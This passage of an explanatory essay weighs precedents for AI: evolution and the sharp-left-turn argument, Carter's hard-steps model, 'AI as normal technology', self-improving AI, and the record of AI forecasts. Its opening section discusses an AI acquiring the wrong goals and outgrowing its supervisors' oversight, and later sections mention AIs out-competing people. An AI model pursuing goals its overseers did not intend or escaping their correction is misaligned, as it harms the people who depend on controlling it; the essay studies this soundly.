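Soares had combined this point with the argument about speed in an earlier essay, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes. Apes ate because they were hungry, not because they had worked out that eating would help spread their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they still ate out of hunger and didn't adopt the goal of spreading their genes. Soares expects an AI's good behavior to prove similarly shallow when its abilities suddenly increase. The claims about goals and speed are separable, though, since an AI could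 acquire the wrong goals during a slow takeoff or the right ones during a fast takeoff.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that evolution had no goal of making creatures that would pursue genetic success in new surroundings, whereas AI developers can try to make their systems behave well in new situations. Developers can test a model in many settings, correct it in detail and partly inspect how it works.

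Before the book came out, Pope had raised a different problem with Soares's argument, which treats humans as if evolution had trained them on the savanna and then released them into the modern world. Pope argued that each person's brain starts learning afresh, so a child who grows up with ice cream learns in different conditions from an ancestor who never tasted it. On this view, the difference between them doesn't show one trained mind changing its behavior in a new setting.

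Others think evolution did fairly well by its own standard, since humans haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through the galaxy. Yet most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations steady. Evolution has no goals, so it has no standard of its own for judging whether this is a success.

Byrnes avoids this problem by imagining a designer, Ev, who gives the first humans hunger, curiosity and a dislike of pain, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. She would certainly be surprised, though she might be either pleased or horrified. AI developers could be just as surprised by a system that keeps learning and inventing new options for itself.

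Supervisors would have an advantage over Ev, because they wouldn't have to go away. Byrnes thinks that watching an AI while it works could help more than testing it beforehand, since nobody can test how it will respond to options it hasn't invented yet. But supervisors can correct an AI only if they understand what it is doing, and the faster it learns, the less time they have to work that out.

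## What follows from technological intelligence having arisen only once on Earth?

Every argument from the rise of humans relies on a single case. Flight has evolved several times on Earth, but as far as anyone knows, only one species in about 4 billion years of life has built a technological civilization. Some people infer from this that minds like ours are extremely unlikely, while others infer that engineers should be able to build them.

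The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought human-like intelligence was unlikely because only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it, as Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. But if each of 50 billion species has an independent one-in-50-billion chance of evolving such intelligence, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. The astronomer Carl Sagan similarly replied to Mayr that many unlikely paths can add up to a likely outcome.

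If we count planets instead of species, technological intelligence has arisen on the only planet known to have life. That looks much more encouraging, but the sample is biased.

### Why every civilization finds a success

Any civilization that studies its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only look back on histories that produced them.

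*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses these two cases to examine an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. They argue that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human engineers can probably produce it too. This assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, but our existence alone may not show that.

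Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten or a thousand people will exist, and one of those people knows only this. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from the people who exist. Someone would be in her position either way, so she considers the two outcomes equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, she also favors outcomes with more people, so she considers a thousand people 100 times as likely as ten.

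The self-indication assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers would then exist. In the example with planets, it multiplies the odds of that view by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should become certain that it does. That is a good reason to be wary of the assumption, though its defenders accept such results. Anyone who rejects it has to look for evidence in the details of life's history.

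### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than that, he argued, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, because the Sun's fuel supply has nothing to do with the pace of evolution. But if it usually takes far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. Carter concluded that this last explanation was the most likely, and that intelligent life is rare.

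Carter proposed that intelligence depends on a few hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the time available on Earth. The origin of life might be one, and the origin of cells with nuclei another. Whether a step is hard depends on how much time is available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

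Carter's formula estimates the number of hard steps from how much longer a planet can support life after intelligence arises. Suppose a planet can support life for T years and intelligence requires one hard step. The step has the same tiny chance of happening each year, so on the rare planets where it happens, it is about equally likely to come at any time. On average it comes halfway through, leaving T/2 years.

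If intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, their dates on the successful planets are like n pins dropped at random on a ruler. The pins divide the ruler into n + 1 pieces, and no piece tends to be longer than the others. The average length of each piece, including the one after the last pin, is therefore

T / (n + 1)

Earth may be able to support complex life for about 5.5 billion years in total, with about 1 billion left. Setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. But the dates vary so much from planet to planet that other numbers fit almost as well. The chance that all n steps happen within the first 4.5 billion years is (4.5/5.5)ⁿ:

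| Hard steps | Average time left | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 82% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 67% |
| 5 | 0.9 billion years | 37% |
| 10 | 0.5 billion years | 13% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 2% |

Earth's history is strong evidence against dozens of hard steps on the way to technological intelligence, but it is little help in deciding between two and five. Even with a single hard step, 18 percent of the planets where such intelligence evolved would have less than a billion habitable years left when it appeared.

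Estimates of the time left have also changed. Carter originally assumed about 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. By 2007 he was using about 1 billion and favored five or six, partly because major changes in the fossil record seemed fairly evenly spaced. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.6 to 1.86 billion years for life on land and finds that more than 1 billion is still likely. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) calculates that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. If large animals could last that long too, the formula would suggest only two or three hard steps.

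### Locks that all seem equally difficult

The formula estimates how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Hanson illustrated this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about attempts that open all five in time. In one such attempt, the three hardest locks might take 15, 17 and 19 minutes, so nobody could tell which was which. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take only 12 to 18 minutes on average in successful attempts.

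Similarly, the last step to humans could have had a one in ten or a one in a trillion chance of happening, and the dates would look much the same.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligent life to arise. They began with possible waiting times of up to 10¹⁰ billion years and gave every order of magnitude equal weight. In a model with two steps, the origin of life and the origin of intelligence, 42 percent of the weight initially went to waiting times that gave a planet like Earth more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligent life. That share fell to less than 3 percent after they took into account when the two steps happened on Earth.

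The researchers concluded that intelligent life is exceptionally rare. But the dates are evidence only against short waiting times, so the result depends heavily on how many extremely long ones they allow at the start. They acknowledge that their upper limit on waiting times was arbitrary. If they had set it at about 16 billion years, half of the final weight would have gone to waiting times that gave more than a 10 percent chance of success.

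The dates are more informative about the change from apes to humans. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived, about 6 million years ago, because hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two came within 6 million years of each other is about one in 180. If Carter's model is right, language, teaching and planning probably didn't each require a separate, extremely unlikely event.

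### Did life have to wait for oxygen?

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why humans should have arrived so much later than evolution required. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) offer one in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so they couldn't have survived during the first 91 percent of Earth's history. Fire needs even more oxygen, about 88 percent of today's level. Animals and cells with nuclei need much less, but even they probably couldn't have evolved in the first half of Earth's history.

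If humans became possible 400 million years ago and Earth will stay habitable for another billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through the time available. That isn't late, so we don't need hard steps to explain the timing, which undermines Carter's reasoning about the dates.

Carter had already replied to a version of this objection that living things produced the oxygen, so the wait for oxygen may have been a wait for hard steps. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the gas may have needed only time to accumulate. But this kind of photosynthesis seems to have evolved only once, so it may have been a hard step.

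Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas. If hard steps must be followed by waits that add up to D years, the average date of the last step becomes

(nT + D) / (n + 1)

With T at 5.7 billion years and D at 1.5 billion, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson still counts the origin of humans as a hard step, because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. This is a good objection to relying on oxygen alone, which doesn't explain why no dinosaur developed technology. However, intelligence might also require a long series of changes that are each fairly likely but take time.

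Telescopes could help settle part of the dispute. If many planets have the mixture of oxygen and methane that photosynthesis tends to produce, photosynthesis probably wasn't hard to evolve. Watson expects such planets to be very rare, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough. Neither result would show how likely apes were to evolve into humans.

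### Other reasons for a single success

Mills and colleagues also question whether one-off events in evolution are improbable, though they don't claim to have refuted Carter. The first species to acquire an ability may take over the available space and food, preventing others from developing it. Or several species may have acquired it, with all but one dying out without leaving a trace.

The history of photosynthesis shows how easily the second could happen. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago and kept it as part of itself. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Researchers know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion years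 ago, we would probably not know about it.

Humans may have blocked rivals in a similar way. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our relatives before our species drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Because Neanderthals shared most of our evolutionary history, they are poor evidence that intelligence could evolve again from a different starting point.

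Mills and colleagues doubt that any single ability sets humans apart. They note that crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and even microbes sense changes around them and coordinate their responses. They also quote a review by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke that found "no higher cognitive abilities that are unique to humans in a strict sense". Like the experiments on apes, this is evidence against a wholly new ability, but it doesn't show that the human combination of abilities was likely to arise.

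Intelligence might also be rare because it is usually a disadvantage. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, argues that a human brain isn't especially difficult to evolve, since it grew largely because the fetus's rapid brain growth continued into infancy. The ancestors of whales changed at least as dramatically when they returned to the sea, and other land animals have made the same move. Arold suspects that natural selection usually works against human-like intelligence, partly because the emotional and social complexity it requires can be harmful. This is speculative, but if it is right, the lack of a second case is only weak evidence that AI is hard to build, because engineers select for intelligence deliberately.

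Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, think that human language was a hard step. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. They compare this to the origin of the genetic code, since genes contain the instructions for building the molecules that read them. They conjecture that few living things get past either obstacle. Even if they are right about evolution, an AI that learns from human writing doesn't have to invent language.

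### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Traits that humans didn't need for their own evolution are better evidence of how often a trait evolves than human intelligence is. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the sonar that bats use. Suppose it evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, and both seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The selection effect doesn't interfere, because people could have existed without bats.

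Clever animals outside our ancestry provide similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses now have large nervous systems and good memories, and can use tools. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to apes in some mental abilities.

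If a worm's descendants had only a one in a million chance of becoming as clever as an octopus, our own ancestors must still have done so, or we wouldn't be here. But we would have no reason to expect octopuses to have done so too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise say that an evolutionary step can't be exceptionally rare if it happened twice independently. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

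Clever animals provide only limited evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. They all inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and that ancestor may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Similarly, the very different eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution couldn't easily extend to human-level thought.

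Crows and octopuses are clever but have not built civilizations, so the evidence covers the path from worms to clever animals but not from clever animals to humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution moderately supports the view that human-level AI is feasible. By their reasoning, the path from clever animals to humans could still include one very improbable step.

### Rare in nature, but hard to build?

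Even if human intelligence evolved easily, copying the process could be impractical. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal brains within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could leave out much of the detail, such as the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, but nobody knew how much computation this would save. If evolution produced intelligence only because it ran on countless planets, copying it would take far more computation.

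AI developers avoided this cost by training models on human writing, so their success doesn't show that evolution was likely to produce humans.

Something extremely unlikely to arise in nature may still be possible to reproduce. A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10 billion combinations. Someone testing one per second could need more than 300 years to open it, but anyone who sees the right combination used can repeat it in seconds. Engineers don't fully know how a human mind works, but they can study working brains.

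Being the only species on Earth to develop technological intelligence doesn't make humans different in kind. A winning lottery ticket may be the only one that makes anyone rich, but it was printed the same way as the others. To show that human minds have a mechanism that other animals lack, researchers have to compare the minds themselves rather than count how many species built civilizations.

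## Is AI best compared with earlier technologies?

Humans are the only species on Earth to have built a technological civilization, but they have developed many powerful technologies, and historians know a good deal about how these spread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such technologies are the best precedents for AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to remain under human control as it transforms the economy over several decades.

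In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to make clear that they rejected the view of AI as an exception. They don't use the word to mean minor.

### How electricity reached the factory floor

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and adoption, which people often treat as one process. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with a language model built in. Adoption is when people and organizations start using the products and change how they work. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a laboratory breakthrough may take decades to affect the economy.

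Electricity is the standard example. A nineteenth-century factory typically had one large steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work. The economist Paul David studied this change, which seems obvious now but took decades, as Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email*. Practical motors were available in the 1880s, but factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

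Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI, in passages that the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it is too dangerous to let cars learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem with drug testing and economic policy, where experiments affect people.

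The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades show only how inefficiently AI has learned from experience. This is partly right, although teenagers have already spent 16 years learning to see and move. But better learning wouldn't remove the long wait for drug trial results.

### A tool or another species?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence on which people who expect AI to surpass humanity often place mice, chimpanzees, people and future AI. They doubt that one scale can rank different species, and they think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. In their view, human intelligence is special because people master tools, not because of their biology. They count AI among those tools, so they think better AI makes its users more capable too.

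The AI Futures Project answers, with a joke about size, that an imprecise scale can still show a big enough difference. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide may be larger or smaller than a person, depending on how one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger than both.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI settles the question by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. It uses chess as an example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computers, but since about 2013 the human partner has added nothing.

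Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think few real tasks resemble it. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because some of the error comes from chance and can't be removed. But more tasks have already turned out to be like chess than they seem to have expected. Researchers predicting protein shapes were stuck at about 40 percent accuracy, and the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension, when people had proved it only up to three dimensions.

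### When a technology improves itself

Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the original essay, describes a more basic worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Cars changed the world, he writes, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks in *Import AI 458* that people may soon build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor (Clark, 2026). According to Thompson, Clark puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 percent.

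Earlier technologies contributed to their own improvement. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. But people still had to work out each new design. AI would differ in kind from these technologies if it could also work out the new designs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI development to grow gradually, and note that developers already rely heavily on it. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous change, but points out that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

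A formula that engineers use for computers shows how a gradual change could have a late, steep effect. If AI does a share p of a project s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people. If it does half of the work, the project goes about twice as fast, because people still take just as long to do the other half. At 90 percent the project goes about nine times as fast, at 99 percent about 50 times, and at 100 percent 100 times, so most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last tenth of the work.

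The dispute is therefore largely about whether that last tenth can be automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, in regulations, institutions and the need for real-world data, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive for hospitals but less so for AI companies, which, as the AI Futures Project notes, face little regulation and quickly adopt their own latest models. But these companies still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments.

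### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case.

Two months later they published a joint statement with their main opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

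Narayanan said in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that the framework was correct "unless and until" something such as self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

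Narayanan concedes a lot with the condition in his lecture. The history of electricity may show how quickly businesses will adopt a given AI system, but it can't show whether AI will learn to design its successors. To predict that, forecasters have to study how AI research works.

### Slow effects and unusual causes

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics also deny that slow effects make AI an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about institutions and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it.

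Suppose AI does 1 percent of the work in an economy, and its share doubles every year. After three years it does 8 percent. It would also do about 8 percent by then if its share rose by a steady 2.3 percentage points a year. After seven years, however, it would do 17 percent of the work with steady growth and all of it with doubling. A forecaster therefore learns more from whether the yearly increases are growing than from how small the total still is.

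According to the same reply, every earlier technology complemented human thinking, while AI imitates it. This is too strong, because mechanical calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. But AI does many kinds of mental work, not just one, so the workers it displaces may have fewer other jobs to move to. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that people turned to mental work when machines replaced their muscle power, and that it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines replaced their brain power. Horses had no other work to move to when engines replaced them.

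Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to work at controlling AI and deciding how to use it. That is plausible as long as human supervision improves the results. In chess, human supervision no longer improves the computer's moves, although people still prefer to watch other people play.

### Adoption, jobs and output so far

People tried generative AI, which produces text and images, faster than they bought personal computers. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used it, while computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot can be free, and most people used AI only occasionally. More recent surveys, reported in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* and Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, also find that many more people have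 AI than depend on it:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| American adults who used generative AI, August 2024 | 40% |
| Share of American work hours spent using it, August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% |
| Workers worldwide who use generative AI daily, latest PwC survey | 14% |
| Workers worldwide who use AI agents, latest PwC survey | 6% |
| Respondents who say AI adds to their operating profits, McKinsey 2026 | 37% |

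In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

Estimates of how many doctors use AI can depend on what the survey asks. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. A doctor can use ChatGPT for a clinical decision without asking it about a diagnosis. The AI Futures Project adds that the boldest users matter more than the average, so a cautious hospital is a poor guide to how an AI company or an army will behave.

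Some barriers to adoption can also disappear quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day, which Narayanan and Kapoor took as a sign of slow adoption. Usage rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI could make this change with a software update, whereas factory owners had to physically rearrange their machines.

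Employment and output have so far followed the normal pattern. Thompson wrote in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, had rising employment and pay. The IMF (December 2025) called AI's contribution to productivity modest and expected that companies would have to change how they work to benefit fully, as they had with steam and electricity. These figures are evidence that AI has not already caused mass unemployment, but they are too broad to rule out harm to particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job. They are also little guide to what more capable systems would do.

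AI differs most from earlier technologies, such as electric motors, in its ability to do research, including proving theorems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that companies have released papers that mathematicians find almost impossible to read, and that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct. Invention has sped up enormously, but the people who have to absorb the results still read at human speed, which causes the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts.

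### Microscopes, bombs and new species

Some economists compare AI with the microscope, which raised output mainly by helping scientists discover things. This comparison describes AI's effect on research better than a comparison with electricity does. But unlike a microscope, AI can choose what to examine and explain what it finds.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for sudden change. Uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so the earlier history of explosives was no guide to their power. The comparison also covers the military race between countries and the danger of a catastrophe. However, a bomb has hardly any civilian use, so it doesn't spread through offices and schools. It also can't make decisions, and nobody can copy it like a file. Even so, the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips, somewhat as bombs depend on enriched uranium.

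Comparing AI with a new species draws attention to competition. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two imaginary countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, and the other invests in resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first, even if no AI initially wanted to dominate. A comparison with electricity would miss this risk, because electricity doesn't pursue anything. But a species reproduces on its own, while today's AI depends on people for chips and power. Developers also choose AI's traits, and Hanson noted that AIs could copy improvements from one another.

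The same article compares AI with the major transitions in evolution, such as the change from single cells to animals and plants. It predicts that AI will first merge with existing organizations, for example in a company with a human owner and machines doing the research and operations. Bacteria survived the rise of animals, and some came to live in animals' guts, so people might also keep a place in a world with AI. The comparison captures how separate parts can become a larger, more powerful whole. But the cells in an animal's body cooperate largely because they share the same genes, and people and AIs have no equivalent bond. The transition to animals also took many millions of years, so it can't show how fast AI will bring change.

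Each comparison helps with different predictions. The history of electricity is a reasonable guide to how fast an insurance company will reorganize around AI, but a poor one to whether AIs will compete with people for resources.

### Can anyone refute the claim that AI is different?

Some skeptics complain that people who fear AI can dismiss any precedent. If past technologies spread slowly, those people can reply that a superintelligence would find a way around the delays. If earlier predictions of doom failed, they can say the predictions weren't about superintelligence, and if today's AI seems harmless, they can say it isn't the kind they meant. In the skeptics' view, nobody has specified the future system in detail, so people who fear it can always claim that it differs from past cases in whatever way their argument requires.

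The complaint is fair when "AI is different" is the whole argument. But the opposite view can be just as hard to refute. Someone who dismisses every predicted break because earlier ones didn't happen would also have dismissed farming and the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis can seem almost tautological to people who share its assumptions. They also say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt the thesis, because they are predicting slow effects, not slow progress.

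A claim that a new technology differs from earlier ones can be tested when it includes a mechanism and a result that the mechanism should produce. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a splitting atom could release neutrons that would split other atoms. If each split caused at least one more on average, the reaction would sustain itself. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, counted the neutrons as they added each layer, and used the counts to predict when the reaction would become self-sustaining. A reference class of earlier explosives would not have helped them make that prediction. The pile behaved as predicted, more than two years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb.

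Self-improvement in AI can be tested in a similar way, because it implies that AI should speed up AI research by a growing amount. *AI 2027* predicted how large this speedup would be. Second Thoughts reports that the forecasters later estimated that overall progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, but the speedup from AI was only 17 percent of what they had expected by then. This shortfall counts against their timing and shows that this claim about how AI differs from earlier technologies can fail a test. It doesn't refute the mechanism, since the formula above gives only a small speedup until AI can do nearly all of the work. A better test would track which parts of the research still need people, and whether that list gets shorter with each new model.

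## How have forecasts of AI progress based on past patterns done?

By late 2026, enough predictions about AI had reached their target dates for researchers to compare the methods behind them. Suppose someone in 2022 wanted to predict AI's score on a mathematics test in 2025. She could assume that little would change and guess a score close to the current one. She could plot the scores from earlier years and extend the line. She could estimate how much computation a human brain performs and work out when AI developers could afford that much. Or she could model causes, asking what developers were likely to try next and what would happen if it worked.

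Modeling causes is an inside view. The other methods rely on something that already exists, whether the present state of AI, its recent progress or the human brain. Many forecasters combine methods.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people predicted threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events accurately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

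| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who gives rain a 10 percent chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it rains, but all four results here surprised the forecasters in the same direction. Better language models probably helped with all four, so together they amount to one large surprise rather than four independent ones.

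The superforecasters' views on spending help explain it. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected spending on AI training to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34 to 91 percent. Over five years, growth of 11 percent a year raises spending by less than 70 percent, while growth of 91 percent a year multiplies it by about 25.

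The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons. The median prediction was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Assuming little change would have worked well for carbon capture and badly for AI, so someone using that method first has to know which technologies are about to advance quickly.

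Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. These results are less relevant to AI than they seem, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which helped the rules. A rule that predicts no change does badly on AI tests where scores are rising quickly.

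Another misleading pattern is that people have repeatedly overhyped AI. Anyone who lowered the 2022 forecasts for that reason would have made them worse. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, described the view that we should discount current predictions because of this past hype. It is a reasonable outside view, and the field did go through cycles of optimism and disappointment.

### Extending a trend

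The 2016 survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave a reason to trust trends. It argued that although nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular.

A trend is a past pattern, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that whatever caused the recent growth will continue, even if she doesn't know what the cause was. But she doesn't have to decide whether AI resembles electricity, apes or farming, because she is comparing AI with its own recent past.

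In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute made one such prediction about AI's own ability to forecast events. The institute measured accuracy with the Brier score, in which lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance to something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. The best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in a year and a quarter. The institute therefore expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

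By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The prediction seems to have been good, but the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

Extending a trend is harder when its pace changes. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the slower pace and 64-fold at the faster one.

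In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how long these tasks could be by the end of the year with AI still completing them 80 percent of the time. The figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Doubling every seven months would give almost exactly that, while doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. One model could be an outlier, but the panel seems to have still been following the older seven-month trend.

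The opposite mistake is to extend a short burst of growth too far. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing fast enough to multiply 85-fold in a year. At that rate, its revenue would equal current world GDP in early 2028. The growth has to slow before then, but we can't tell from the trend when it will.

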